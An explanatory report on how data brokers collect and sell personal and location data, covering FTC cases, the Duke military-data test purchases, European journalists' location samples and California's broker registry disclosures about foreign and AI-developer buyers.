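# Data Brokers and the Limits on AI Development: How Purchased Personal Data Gets Past Export Controls, Data Localization and Privacy Law

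## What do data brokers sell, and how could their sales weaken limits on AI?

A data broker is a business that collects and sells personal information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. Brokers gather data from public records, phone apps and website trackers, and they sell it to advertisers, insurers, lenders, investigators and governments. Some offer more than 10,000 types of data, according to *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Much of the trade is routine and useful. Companies use brokered data to check identities and catch fraud, and public health researchers use it too.

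Governments limit which data and technology may cross borders and what companies may do with personal information. Data brokers may offer a way around those limits, because a foreign government, a foreign AI company or a developer careless about consent might buy the data that the rules are meant to withhold. There is good evidence that such buyers can get the data. The evidence that having it makes AI models more capable is weaker and depends heavily on the kind of model.

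### From a phone app to a buyer

Suppose someone installs a free speedometer app and lets it use the phone's location to calculate speed. The developer earns money by showing advertisements through a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made package of code from an advertising company. Android has no separate location permission for SDKs, so the advertising company's code has the same access to the phone's location as the app. According to Cohen and Budington (2026) in *Developers*, an investigation for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Android's precise location setting is accurate to about 160 feet, and sometimes to 10 feet.

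The EFF investigators also routed a test phone's traffic through a machine they controlled and saw two apps, GPS Speedometer and QR Scanner, send precise coordinates to an advertising company called BidMachine. Neither app showed a notice first. Users have downloaded the speedometer more than 10 million times and the scanner, which has no obvious need for location data, more than 50 million times. BidMachine replied that it gets location only when the user has granted the app permission, and that the apps' publishers are responsible for consent.

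The coordinates usually come with an advertising identifier, a code that the phone gives to apps and advertisers. Anyone who holds records from several apps can use it to match those from the same device. Users can reset the code, but this does not always prevent matching, because some SDKs link it to a permanent identifier. *Your Signal, Their Data* (Girish, Reardon and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 SDKs in 9,976 Android apps. These SDKs scan for nearby Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals, which can also be used to locate a phone. The study found that 19% of them linked resettable identifiers to permanent ones.

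When the app has space for an advertisement, the advertising company auctions it by sending a description of the device, often with its location, to as many as thousands of potential bidders. Location brokers have joined these auctions partly to collect the descriptions. Developers have a reason to allow this, since location data can raise the price of their advertising space, but many may not know where the data ends up. Files that hackers stole from the broker Gravy Analytics in 2025 indicated that its data may have come from thousands of apps, and many of the developers told journalists that they had never dealt with the company.

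Other brokers get their data without the auction. When the FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency) settled with X-Mode, later called Outlogic, in 2024, it said the company had put its own SDK into other companies' apps, run its own apps and bought data from other brokers.

Gravy Analytics was both an aggregator and a broker, pooling location data and packaging it for sale. In its *Complaint* of December 2024 against Gravy and its subsidiary Venntel, the FTC said that Gravy bought its data from suppliers, some of whom had bought it from other suppliers, and collected none from phones itself. Gravy claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. Each record held a latitude and longitude, the time, an advertising identifier and an internet address, and the records Venntel sold could also include the name of the app they came from.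 Gravy asked in its support documents for coordinates to at least five decimal places, which locates a phone to within about a meter. Customers received files daily or weekly, or searched the data through an automated connection, and could get at least three years of history. Gravy sold to businesses, and Venntel sold to government contractors and other public sector customers.

These are allegations, though many rest on the companies' own marketing and internal documents. The following month, the FTC (2025) finalized an order that prohibits the two companies from unlawfully selling sensitive location data.

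Such a record carries no name, a fact brokers have relied on, but this offers little protection. A buyer can usually identify the owner of a phone that spends every night at one address and every weekday at another, a process called re-identification. Venntel advertised this method to potential customers, saying it had followed one "VIP Device" for 90 days and found where the owner slept and worked, and which other US government buildings the owner visited. A buyer can also skip this step, since some brokers sell lists that match advertising identifiers to names, postal addresses and phone numbers. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026), the FTC accused another broker, Kochava, of selling location records already linked to such identifying details. Kochava settled, and under the FTC's *Kochava Order* (2026) it neither admits nor denies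 the charge.

Phone owners sometimes agreed to this, but only nominally. One of Gravy's suppliers showed users a screen that began "Let's get you some cash" and asked for their location to display nearby stores and offers. The screen did not mention brokers or governments.

### What is in the catalog

Location is the best-documented product, and brokers derive many others from it. They can infer health data, for instance, from the places people visit. X-Mode supplied a clinical research company with information about people who had visited certain medical facilities around Columbus, Ohio, and then a pharmacy or infusion center. Gravy drew a virtual boundary around breast cancer events and gave a customer the identifiers of the phones inside it.

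Financial products include credit histories and estimates of how risky a person is to insure. Identity data covers names, home addresses and dates of birth, and some brokers hold more. California's registration form for brokers includes questions about passport and Social Security numbers, biometric data and immigration status, according to Francis (2026) in *The Boundaries of Data Brokerage*. Many brokers build profiles using records of web browsing, which trackers gather as a person moves from site to site. They also use public records and app data, according to Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026) in *Privacy Without Remedy*, a study of whether brokers obey California's privacy law.

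Brokers also sell traits they have inferred. Gravy offered more than 1,100 "audience segments," including "Early Risers," "Women's Health" and "Likely Republican Voter," and claimed to have placed over 250 million devices in at least one segment. It based the voter label on a phone's presence at Republican events and at venues linked to conservative topics, so the label might also have been applied to a reporter or caterer working at those events. Anyone who trains a model on purchased inferred traits is therefore training it on the broker's guesses, including any errors.

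### Brokers, vendors and first parties

Companies that deal directly with consumers sell personal data, as data brokers do. In 2024 it emerged that General Motors had been selling its customers' driving data, without their consent, to two data brokers. The brokers turned the data into risk scores for auto insurers, and some drivers saw their premiums rise or lost their coverage. General Motors' sale is called a first-party sale because the drivers were its own customers, while the brokers' sale of the scores was a third-party sale, by companies most of the drivers had probably never heard of.

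US state laws draw this line in different places. Suppose a shop once sold someone a lamp and now sells that person's location history, which it acquired elsewhere. According to Francis, California would treat the shop as a data broker for that history, because the customer never knowingly handed it over. Oregon would exempt the shop because of the earlier lamp sale. New Jersey's law is the broadest and requires companies to register if they sell their own customers' data to brokers.

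Data vendors, by contrast, make, collect or license datasets for training AI. Scale AI pays crowd workers to label examples, and Mercor hires experts to write new ones. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) maps 78 deals for training data and classifies how buyers pay. Its priced examples are books, news archives, music, video, expert labor and Reddit users' posts, for which Google pays Reddit roughly $60 million a year in a first-party sale, without a broker. Phone location records are not among these examples, but the paper draws on public announcements, company filings and press reports, where an undisclosed purchase from a broker would not appear.

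The categories overlap. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, names the credit bureau Experian as a supplier of commercial data. LexisNexis, which sells legal and personal records, now markets data for training AI models, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). The survey also reports allegations that leading AI labs buy from brokers, but no confirmation from the labs. Some brokers have told California's registry that they sell to developers of generative AI.

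### Three ways a model can use data

An AI model is a large set of numbers that turns an input into an output, and it acquires its abilities through training. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The right answer is the next piece of text for a language model, and whether a payment was fraudulent for a fraud detector. Developers train foundation models, such as those behind today's chatbots, on very broad data so that they can later adapt them to many tasks. Once training ends, a developer can delete the dataset and keep what the model has learned from it.

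Fine-tuning takes a model that has already been trained and trains it further on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. A company might fine-tune a general language model on customer profiles until it guesses incomes well. Fine-tuning matters here because the buyer of a modest dataset does not need to build a model from nothing. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarizes the findings of an international panel of scientists, a growing share of the improvement in AI systems comes from work done after the main training run, such as fine-tuning.

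Giving data to a finished model along with a question does not change the model, so it is no more capable afterwards. A person can paste the data in, or software can look up the relevant records and add them. For example, an analyst could give a model a month of phone locations and ask which devices are near a naval base at night. The answer might be valuable to the analyst, and the model could not have given it without the records. Much of the disagreement about brokers and AI comes from confusing this use of data with training.

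### The limits, and a claim with four links

Three kinds of restriction are at issue. Export controls, such as the US controls on advanced AI chips, limit the sending of specified goods, software or technology to specified countries or buyers, so that rivals do not gain military or strategic strength from them. Data localization laws require organizations to keep certain data inside a country, or to get approval before sending it abroad, so that it stays under the home government's control. Privacy law restricts what organizations may do with personal information, to protect the people it describes. The US Justice Department's bulk data rule, in force since April 2025, combines elements of all three by restricting sales of sensitive personal data to China, Russia and four other countries.

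The claim that data brokers undermine these limits has four links, and it needs all of them:

1. The data is for sale.
2. The law allows the sale, or nobody enforces the law against it.
3. The buyer is one the rules exist to exclude.
4. The data improves an AI model, or improves what someone can do with one.

Any of these can fail. A broker may turn away a suspicious customer, and researchers' test purchases can reveal whether it does. A regulator may stop the sale, as the FTC did with some of Gravy's. The buyer may be a property company choosing a site, but it is hard to be sure the data will go no further. Gravy's suppliers had suppliers, and nothing in the technology stops Gravy's customers from reselling the data. Every holder can sell a dataset repeatedly and still have it.

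The data may also do little to improve the model. *Selling Training Data* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, assumes a buyer who already has private data and pays for more only to improve on it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas make a related point about real markets, where a dataset's value depends on what the buyer already has. A Chinese company with hundreds of millions of app users may gain very little from a broker's file on Americans if it wants a better general model, but it may gain much more if it wants to learn about Americans.

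Purchased personal data can cause harm even when it does nothing for AI. In 2021, a group of Colorado Catholics used purchased app location data to expose a priest's visits to gay venues, and he had to resign. Whether such sales also weaken the limits on AI depends on the four links, which the sections below examine in turn, beginning with what a foreign buyer can get and what it costs.

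## How much can a foreign buyer get, and at what price?

Much of the public evidence comes from a Duke University team that spent a year trying to buy data on the US military, with funding from the military academy at West Point. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023) searched the websites of 533 data brokers and found the word "military" more than 7,000 times. They then asked 12 US brokers for records on service members, and three sold them records.

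### What the sellers checked

The researchers wanted to see how much sellers would find out about a buyer on their own. They registered a vaguely named internet domain, used freshly wiped laptops with a Chicago internet connection, and gave only their first names on calls. They truthfully told brokers that they were doing market research on consumer data and military personnel, because they had not sought the university's approval to deceive anyone.

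Five of the 12 brokers, including all three that sold data, verified nothing beyond payment details. One seller asked to confirm the buyers' identity by phone, but then told them they could skip the call by paying by wire transfer instead of credit card. Another asked for a sample of the mail they planned to send to the people on the list, but dropped the request when they said they would not contact anyone. The third refused to sell health data on members of the armed forces because of an internal rule, but sold data on their religion, net worth and credit rating.

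Of the other nine brokers, the team walked away from four, which had asked for a tax form or a confidentiality agreement or seemed to offer much the same data. The other five balked or stopped replying, mostly over a rejected card or doubts that the buyers were a real company. Only one of the five, a location broker, objected to the subject itself, saying it did not sell location data around military bases, schools, hospitals or abortion clinics. Another location broker explained how easily it could work out which phones "lived" on a base, and then stopped answering emails.

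The team picked brokers likely to hold military data, so its three sales from 12 approaches are not an industry average, though a buyer needs only one broker to agree.

### What the money bought

Sherman and colleagues made eight purchases, five through the US identity and three through one that appeared to be in Singapore. Every record included a name, a home address and an email address. The team numbered the brokers instead of naming them.

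| Buyer appeared to be in | Seller | Records | Price per record | Other details included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Broker 3 | 5,000 active-duty personnel | $0.20 | Military branch or agency |
| US | Broker 3 | 5,000 relatives and friends of personnel | $0.20 | None |
| US | Broker 3 | 15,000 personnel | about $0.22 | 15 health conditions |
| US | Broker 4 | 5,000 active-duty personnel | $0.125 | Cell phone number |
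| US | Broker 6 | 4,951 active-duty personnel around Washington, DC | $0.213 | Politics, religion, income, net worth, credit rating, marital status |
| Singapore | Broker 3 | 5,000 personnel and veterans | $0.32 | Cell phone number |
| Singapore | Broker 4 | 5,000 personnel and veterans | $0.12 | Cell phone number, age, marital status, home value, interest in gambling |
| Singapore | Broker 6 | 5,048 personnel and veterans | $0.25 | Religion, ethnicity, net worth, credit rating, ages and sexes of children |

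Together these files held 49,999 records and cost a little over $10,000. The US identity alone obtained records on nearly 30,000 service members.

The price per record falls sharply for larger orders. Broker 6 listed basic contact details at 20 cents a record for 2,500 people and one cent a record for 1.5 million or more, so a file on 1.5 million people would cost about $15,000. Additional facts add little to the price. A broker from which the team did not buy quoted half a cent per person for an interest in casinos, one cent for income and 1.5 cents for a credit rating. Any government, or even a small company, could afford these prices.

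The quality of the data is doubtful. In the file on personnel around Washington, 72% of the people were Republicans and 51% were women. Surveys and government figures put those shares at about 34% and 17% for the military as a whole. The broker may have had data on an unusual slice of the force, or some people in the file may not have been service members. In the health file, one person was listed as having all 15 conditions, from asthma to Alzheimer's disease. In the last file in the table, the religion field was blank for about half the people, and the number of children sometimes contradicted their listed ages and sexes. An intelligence officer looking for someone with debts and a security clearance can tolerate such errors, because he can check a promising name in other ways.

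### When the buyer seemed to be abroad

In the foreign half of the test, the team contacted the three sellers and one of the location brokers again, using a .asia domain and a website hosted on a server in Singapore. All three sellers sold data to the team again.

Broker 6 did not ask who the buyers were or what they wanted the data for. It also let them focus the search on Fort Bragg, Quantico and Fort A.P. Hill, though only a few dozen of the 5,048 records had addresses on or beside those bases. Broker 3 no longer asked for a sample of mail, but it charged more and offered only contact details, without the health conditions it had sold before. Broker 4 hesitated most. Its representative wrote of "having a hard time internally" because the company could not vet the buyers and their domain ended in .asia. It still sold them everything they had asked for except income and credit data, and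 suggested they take 100,000 records at once. The researchers could not tell whether the differences came from the buyer's apparent location or from dealing with a different salesperson.

The test is limited evidence of how sellers would treat hostile buyers. The invoices and wire forms carried Duke's address in North Carolina, and the Singapore website said the group belonged to the university, so a seller who looked at either might have been reassured. However, the researchers saw no sign that any seller had visited the website, and only Broker 4 asked them to confirm the address. An intelligence service would also have been more willing to lie. The test shows that sellers barely scrutinized a buyer with a foreign address, but nobody knows how they would have treated a customer they suspected of working for Beijing.

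The sales also took place before the US restricted such trade in 2024 and 2025. A broker now has a legal reason to ask who is buying, although Singapore is not one of the six countries named in the bulk data rule.

### Three billion locations, free of charge

The Duke team bought no location data, partly because of the cost. One location broker told them it could supply coordinates between five days and three years old, but it would not discuss prices without a confidentiality agreement. Journalists in Germany got such data without paying.

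In 2024, the Bavarian public broadcaster BR and the news site netzpolitik.org contacted a US broker through Datarade, a Berlin marketplace that introduces buyers to sellers. The broker sent them a preview of 3.6 billion locations from 11 million phones in Germany over two months, or about five locations per phone per day, according to the German parliamentary paper *BT Drucksache 21 2855* (2025). Brokers offer such samples to attract subscribers. One of the journalists told members of DVD, a German data protection association, that the companies must have known who they were dealing with, according to DVD (2026).

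The journalists then worked with Wired to look for phones at military sites. *Tackling Data Brokerage Threats to American National Security* (Sherman, 2024) gives their counts at three bases. In 2025, BR, netzpolitik.org and partners including Le Monde repeated the exercise in Brussels, using new samples with 278 million locations from Belgium. *All you need to know about how adtech data exposes the EU* (netzpolitik.org, 2025) gives the Brussels counts.

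| Site | Phones | Locations recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Büchel Air Base, where the US reportedly keeps up to 15 nuclear weapons | up to 189 | 38,474 |
| Grafenwöhr Training Area | up to 1,257 | 191,415 |
| Ramstein Air Base | nearly 2,000 | 164,223 |
| European Commission headquarters, Brussels | 264 | about 2,000 |
| European Parliament, Brussels | 756 | about 5,800 |
| NATO headquarters, Brussels | 543 | about 9,600 |

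A phone on a base may not belong to a soldier. Some phones at Ramstein were at the schools for the children of military personnel, and others may have belonged to visitors or contractors. A phone whose advertising identifier was reset may also appear in the data as two phones. The Brussels data was much sparser, with about eight locations per phone inside the Commission's headquarters, compared with about 200 per phone at Büchel.

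Even so, the sparse data was enough to identify people. The journalists used the Brussels samples to find the home addresses of five current or former EU employees, three of them in senior positions. In Germany, they tracked phones from barracks to restaurants and supermarkets, and four phones from Ramstein to brothels. Even without identifying anyone, they could tell from the combined movements at Büchel which entrances people used and what hours they worked, which would help an attacker choose when and where to strike.

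Journalists in the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Ireland have since reached results similar to those in Germany and Belgium, in some cases finding phones at critical sites such as nuclear power plants. Ukrainian soldiers recognized their own positions in the records, according to DW (2026), which broadcast a documentary about the investigation. DVD reported that the German team had analyzed 13.5 billion locations by July 2026, all from samples. The newest of the EU samples dated from July 2025, a few months before the journalists published, according to heise's *Espionage via Online Gray Market*.

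No comparable price list exists for these location files, because the journalists never subscribed. But a free sample could be enough for a buyer who wants only a few weeks of movements around one base.

It is still unclear who first collected the German data. The Florida-based broker told US senator Ron Wyden's office that the data came from Eskimi, a Lithuanian advertising technology company, according to 404 Media and its partners. Eskimi denies any involvement. *The European Front in Commercial Data Exploitation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the Lithuanian origin as established, but the broker's claim is the only evidence so far. If the broker is right, a European company passed Europeans' locations to an American one, which offered them to buyers worldwide through a marketplace in Berlin.

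### The auction gives data to the losers

Location brokers can also collect such data by joining real-time advertising auctions, which work roughly like this:

1. Someone opens a weather app. Advertising code inside the app notifies an ad exchange, a company that runs auctions, that there is a space to sell.
2. The exchange writes a short message called a bid request. It names the app and describes the phone, and it often includes the phone's advertising identifier, internet address and coordinates.
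3. The exchange sends this message to many companies at once, which bid on behalf of advertisers.
4. Each company has about a tenth of a second to look up the identifier in its own records, decide what this person's attention is worth, and offer a price or stay out.
5. The highest bidder pays and its advertisement appears on the screen. All the other companies have received the same message.

Personal data leaks at the third step, because the exchange has to describe the person before companies can decide what to bid. A company that loses every auction still receives these descriptions without paying for them. Exchanges commonly use contracts to forbid bidders from storing or reselling this data, but an exchange cannot easily see what a bidder keeps on its own computers.

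The Bundestag paper states that personal data reaches advertisers and data brokers in this way on a massive scale. It also reports that in 2021 a single catalog from the data marketplace Xandr sorted people into more than 650,000 categories.

The auctions could also help explain why some brokers' files cover so many apps. One dataset the journalists reported on in January 2025 held 380 million locations from 137 countries, linked to about 40,000 apps. A broker is unlikely to have signed contracts with 40,000 app makers. Still, brokers have other sources, and a finished file rarely shows which one a record came from.

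A foreign intelligence service could therefore get the data without a broker by controlling a bidder or buying from one. netzpolitik.org's overview of the investigation names no bidder with ties to China or Russia. The journalists asked the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats in Helsinki, which advises the EU and NATO, whether those countries use advertising data. Its spokesperson called it "only logical" that they would, but this is an informed guess based on motive and opportunity, not evidence of actual use. A company in a friendly country can also pass on what it collects, so a bidder's nationality would not show who ends up with the data.

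### What adversaries are known to have used

The most direct official evidence comes from US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East. On April 14, 2026, it confirmed in written answers to Congress that it had received "multiple threat reports" of "adversary exploitation of commercial location data to target or surveil US personnel" in its region. It had passed warnings to the officers responsible for protecting troops. Wyden (2026) and 13 other lawmakers from both parties attached these answers to a May 28 letter to the Pentagon's chief information officer. They wrote that this was the first time the Defense Department had confirmed such use in an active war zone.

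The command's answer is narrower than some accounts of it. It did not name the adversary, describe the data, explain how the adversary got it or link any attack to it. The lawmakers, not the command, wrote that adversaries are "still able to buy" the locations of US personnel. They also said that the Pentagon had not yet given them the further information they had requested about the reports. Reuters' *Pentagon says US military personnel are reportedly being targeted using location data* (2026) noted that the claim of targeting came from reports reaching military officials. Washington Examiner's *Commercial tracking data being used by adversaries to target US troops* (2026) stated it as fact. CSIS guessed that the adversary was Iran or, failing that, China or Russia.

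An adversary might have bought the data through a front company, collected it from auctions, or stolen it from a broker or a broker's customer. The command's wording is consistent with all three, but its answers show that the phones remained exposed. Troops in the region could still carry personal smartphones, with restrictions on location features, and the Pentagon was still testing a way to switch off one of the advertising settings on government phones.

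In July 2026, Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz, warned defense companies of an increased risk that foreign services would obtain location data in order to approach employees or attack them. Its advisory, *Sicherheits- und Verteidigungsbranche als Zielfläche* (2026), cited the journalists' work but described no case in which a foreign service had done so. The suspected Russian operations it described relied on older methods. Prosecutors accuse one man of sending a Russian intelligence service photographs of military convoys, and two other people of filming a drone supplier's workplace and home address. Someone had also fixed a camera to a lamppost at a railway station near a German-British army unit.

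The best-documented government customer is the United States. Wyden and the other lawmakers noted that its Defense Intelligence Agency has told Congress it buys location data and searches the domestic records without a warrant. In 2016, a contractor showed US special operations commanders how he had used commercial data to follow phones from their own bases to an abandoned cement factory in Syria, reportedly a staging area for American and allied forces. The commanders learned from this that others could use the data against them.

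Several incidents often cited in this debate did not involve a sale by a data broker. The fitness app Strava published a map of its users' exercise routes that revealed the outlines of military bases, some of them secret, and in 2018 the Pentagon restricted location features in deployed areas as a result. China's large collections of data on Americans include records from the US government's personnel office and the Marriott hotel chain, but Sherman attributes both to hacking. The Gravy Analytics files came from a broker, but through a hack. These cases show that foreign governments want personal data and that location records can expose soldiers, but they are not evidence that anyone bought the data.

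The lack of a confirmed purchase by China, Russia or Iran is weak evidence that none has happened. Brokers seldom reveal their customers, and a competent intelligence service would buy through a company that looked harmless. A broker that sold to such a company might not know who the real buyer was, so California's requirement that brokers report sales to foreign actors may miss such sales.

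## Which brokers report selling to AI developers or to foreign adversaries?

Brokers seldom name their customers, but since January 2026 California has required them to state whether they have certain kinds of customer. More than 560 companies have answered, and 33 reported a buyer or recipient tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Within days, seven of the 33 said they had filled in the form incorrectly.

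### What brokers must disclose

California's Delete Act of 2023 requires data brokers to register every January with the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) and describe what they did in the previous calendar year. CalPrivacy publishes most of the answers in an online registry. Until this year, brokers had to disclose whether they collected minors' data, precise geolocation or reproductive health data, but nothing about their buyers.

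California's *Senate Bill No. 361*, which the governor approved in October 2025, added questions for brokers about more kinds of sensitive data, including government identification numbers, immigration status, union membership and biometrics. It also requires each broker to state whether, in the past year, it sold consumers' data to, or shared it with, a foreign actor, the federal government, another state's government, a law enforcement agency acting without a subpoena or court order, or a developer of a generative AI system.

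A foreign actor is the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or any organization that was formed under the laws of one of those countries or has its principal place of business there. The definition covers a two-person marketing agency in Shenzhen as well as the Chinese army, but not a Chinese company's subsidiary that was formed in Singapore and runs its business from there. It also excludes buyers in Cuba and Venezuela, although the bulk data rule restricts sales to both.

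The same law defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" a generative AI system, one that can produce text, images or other content resembling its training data. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's chatbot would probably qualify. A company whose model only sorts or predicts, for example by scoring loan applicants or matching faces, would not, although it has more obvious uses for personal records than a chatbot company does. A broker that sells to a developer must answer yes whatever the data is for, even if the developer only wants a list of sales leads to find customers.

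*Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information*, a September 2026 CalPrivacy advisory to brokers, describes some hard cases. In one, a broker sells to government tourism bureaus in Europe and Asia that want to attract American visitors. In another, a startup working on "the fastest chatbot on the market" buys information from a phone-tracking broker to use in a tool for retailers. The advisory leaves brokers to decide whether these customers count as foreign actors or developers. Under the law's wording, a Chinese tourism bureau would be a foreign actor, a Japanese one would not, and the startup looks like a developer. A broker that reports selling to either group may therefore have made a harmless sale or a dangerous one.

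The Delete Act requires brokers to disclose these sales but does not prohibit them. Whether any of these sales violated PADFAA, the federal law that uses the same list of four countries, depends on what data the broker sold.

### The first answers

CalPrivacy released the new registry on March 24, 2026. Gueorguieva and colleagues, whose study of California's brokers compares its results with the registry, give percentages for 566 brokers. Those percentages work out to these numbers:

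| Kind of recipient | Brokers reporting a sale or sharing | Share of 566 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 52 | 9% |
| Other state governments | 50 | 9% |
| Foreign actors | 33 | 6% |
| Generative AI developers | 31 | 5% |
| Law enforcement | 27 | 5% |

Stanford HAI counts 32 brokers selling to AI developers. The difference of one may reflect a late or corrected entry, since CalPrivacy kept updating the registry until at least July.

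The day after the release, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, published the names of the 33 brokers that had reported foreign recipients. Within two days, seven of them told EPIC that their entries were inaccurate and that they did not sell to or share with foreign actors, according to the updated version of EPIC's *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026). The seven were AggKnowledge, Aviato, Clay Labs, Irys, Media.net, Persistent.id and Warmly.

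The other 26 brokers had not changed their answers as of late March. This does not show that their answers were correct, because a broker that made the same mistake might not have read EPIC's post or might have chosen not to reply.

Five of the 33 also reported collecting precise geolocation, the data that has caused the most alarm about military bases. Two of the five, Irys and Media.net, are among the seven that deny any foreign sales, and Media.net also denies collecting precise geolocation. The other three are CoStar, which sells data on commercial property; Healthcare.com, an insurance site; and Semcasting, an advertising data company. Brokers report what they collect separately from whom they sell to, so the registry does not show which data went to which buyer, and these three could have sold their foreign customers something other than geolocation.

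Many of the 26 sell information about companies and professionals. Preqin covers investment funds, Clarivate covers research and patents, and Lightcast covers the job market. Such databases contain names and work contact details, which are personal information, so an ordinary subscription by a Chinese investment fund might be enough to require a broker to answer yes. That could explain why these companies are on the list, but it is a guess. Brokers can explain their practices on the form but do not have to, and the registry does not show how many people's records went abroad.

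Epsilon, a marketing company, reported having a foreign recipient and collecting reproductive health data. EPIC notes that the Justice Department had earlier charged the company with conspiracy to commit fraud for knowingly selling data on millions of elderly Americans to scammers over a decade.

EPIC also counts 32 of the 33 as collecting both personal information and device identifiers, which together would make it easier to track individuals. But its table combines the two into one category, and the 2025 law bars CalPrivacy from posting a broker's separate answers on contact details and advertising identifiers. The category may therefore include brokers that hold only email addresses.

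### Nine brokers with both kinds of buyer

EPIC's table also lists the other recipients each of the 33 brokers reported. Nine brokers said they had sold data to or shared it with generative AI developers as well as foreign actors.

| Broker | Main business | Also reported selling to or sharing with | Sensitive data it reported collecting | Disputes the foreign entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandwatch | Monitoring social media | Federal and state governments, law enforcement | None listed | No |
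| Clay Labs | Sales leads | None listed | Account logins | Yes |
| MaxMind | Locating internet addresses | Federal and state governments, law enforcement | None listed | No |
| Meltwater | Monitoring news and social media | Federal and state governments, law enforcement | Gender identity | No |
| Moody's | Credit ratings and company data | Federal and state governments, law enforcement | None listed | No |
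| PitchBook | Data on private companies and investors | Federal and state governments, law enforcement | Gender identity | No |
| Similarweb | Estimates of website traffic | None listed | Government ID numbers, citizenship, gender identity | No |
| Socialgist | Posts from online forums and other sites | None listed | None listed | No |
| Warmly | Identifying visitors to business websites | None listed | None listed | Yes |

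Nine of the 566 brokers reported selling to both foreign actors and AI developers, when only about two would be expected if the two were unrelated. But five of the nine reported all five kinds of recipient, which suggests that the overlap comes from large information companies that have customers of every sort and tend to answer yes to everything.

A broker that sold Americans' records to a Chinese AI company would have to report selling to both a foreign adversary and an AI developer. So would a broker that sold company profiles to a bank in Shanghai and forum posts to a chatbot maker in San Francisco, and nothing in the public entries distinguishes the two cases. Similarweb, for example, reports collecting government identification numbers and having a foreign recipient and an AI developer among its customers. Its entry does not show that it gave Social Security numbers to a Chinese AI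 developer, as a reader might conclude. The entry is consistent with Similarweb selling both customers only traffic estimates that included some personal information.

A broker that doesn't report selling to both a foreign actor and an AI developer may still have sold data to a foreign AI developer. If a Chinese developer bought through an American subsidiary, the broker would have to report an AI developer but not a foreign actor. If it bought through a Singapore marketing firm, the broker might truthfully report neither. A foreign company training a model to recognize faces or predict people's movements would not count as a generative AI developer.

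A list of customers and what each received would show whether the seven brokers that have not disputed their entries made the sales they reported. EPIC suggested that California or federal regulators investigate the reported sales, but no regulator has announced the results of such an investigation.

### How many brokers there are

Published totals for California's brokers range from 480 to more than 600, mostly because they describe different dates. The 2024 registry had 480 brokers, 79 of which dealt in precise geolocation, according to The Record's *Dozens of data brokers disclose selling reproductive healthcare info*. The 2025 registry had 522, of which 16%, or about 84, reported collecting precise geolocation.

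Bloomberg Law's *Data Brokers and Their Practices Unmasked* (2026) reported over 500 brokers in March 2026, about 110 of them collecting precise geolocation. The percentages in Gueorguieva and colleagues' table also work out to 110 brokers collecting it, out of 566. By May the registry had about 570 brokers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026).

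The law firm Paul Weiss gave the figure of more than 600 in a memo it wrote after an enforcement case in August. The figure counts the brokers that receive requests through the state's deletion platform, which lets Californians ask every registered broker at once to erase their data. It may differ from the total in CalPrivacy's *California Data Broker Registry*, because the registry lists companies that operated as brokers in 2025 and the platform covers brokers active now.

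The number of brokers reporting that they collect precise geolocation has grown by about 40% in two years. Stricter enforcement may explain part of the increase, because it leads companies that were already selling data to register.

### How far to trust the answers

Customer lists are private, so outsiders can't check whether a broker told the truth about its buyers. But they can check whether brokers have posted on their own websites how many privacy requests they receive from consumers, as they are also required to do. Gueorguieva and colleagues did this for all 522 brokers in the 2025 registry, reading each privacy policy in June 2025 and again 45 days after a July 1 deadline.

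Only 9% of the brokers had posted all the required figures by the second visit, and 45% had posted none. One missing figure is enough to fall short of full compliance, but even the figures posted most often, on requests to delete data or stop selling it, appeared on only 53% of the websites.

The team then examined how 250 of these brokers handle privacy requests, choosing a sample that included brokers with many requests, few requests and no published figures. Weighted to represent the whole registry, the results were poor:

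- 43% of brokers gave consumers no way to exercise all their legal rights.
- 37% demanded proof of identity for requests where the law forbids asking for it.
- 64% had at least one design feature that made requests harder, such as separate forms that asked for the same information. One broker required eight CAPTCHA puzzles in a row.

A broker that neglects its public duty to post the figures may be no more careful with a private form. But California imposes no fine for failing to post them, so the broker might still take care over a form that can cost it money.

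The study also tests the registry more directly by comparing the request figures that brokers reported to CalPrivacy for 2024 with those they posted online, which should have been identical. The researchers could match 457 brokers across both sources, and the figures agreed completely for only 27 of them. Most of the discrepancies arose because a website omitted a figure that the registry contained, but 115 brokers gave different numbers in the two places. Most of these differences were small. However, Tapad, an advertising technology company, posted more than 29 million requests and reported 2,537 to the state, and T-Mobile posted more than 16 million and reported 1.6 million.

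These errors show that brokers often submit numbers to the state that contradict their own websites, and that CalPrivacy published those numbers without catching the contradiction. The errors concern privacy requests, so they do not show that brokers misreported their buyers.

Corporate structure makes the entries harder to interpret. The researchers found groups of brokers that had nearly identical privacy policies but registered separately, often without mentioning each other. Outlogic, the location broker formerly called X-Mode, gave the same mailing address and request figures as a company called Matchbook Data. Venntel, which sold Gravy Analytics' location data to government customers, had nearly the same policy as Unacast, another location company, and neither reported any request figures. The similarities may have innocent explanations, such as a shared lawyer or a recent merger, but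 a reader who checks one company's entry for foreign or AI buyers could miss a related company's sales.

CalPrivacy has begun to fine brokers for inaccurate entries. *Data brokers to pay first fines in Calif. over inaccurate registration information* (Yuan, 2026) reported on July 31, 2026, that three brokers had agreed to pay. The September advisory warned that an incorrect answer costs $200 for each day it stays in the registry, even if the mistake was honest, so an answer left uncorrected for a year would cost $73,000.

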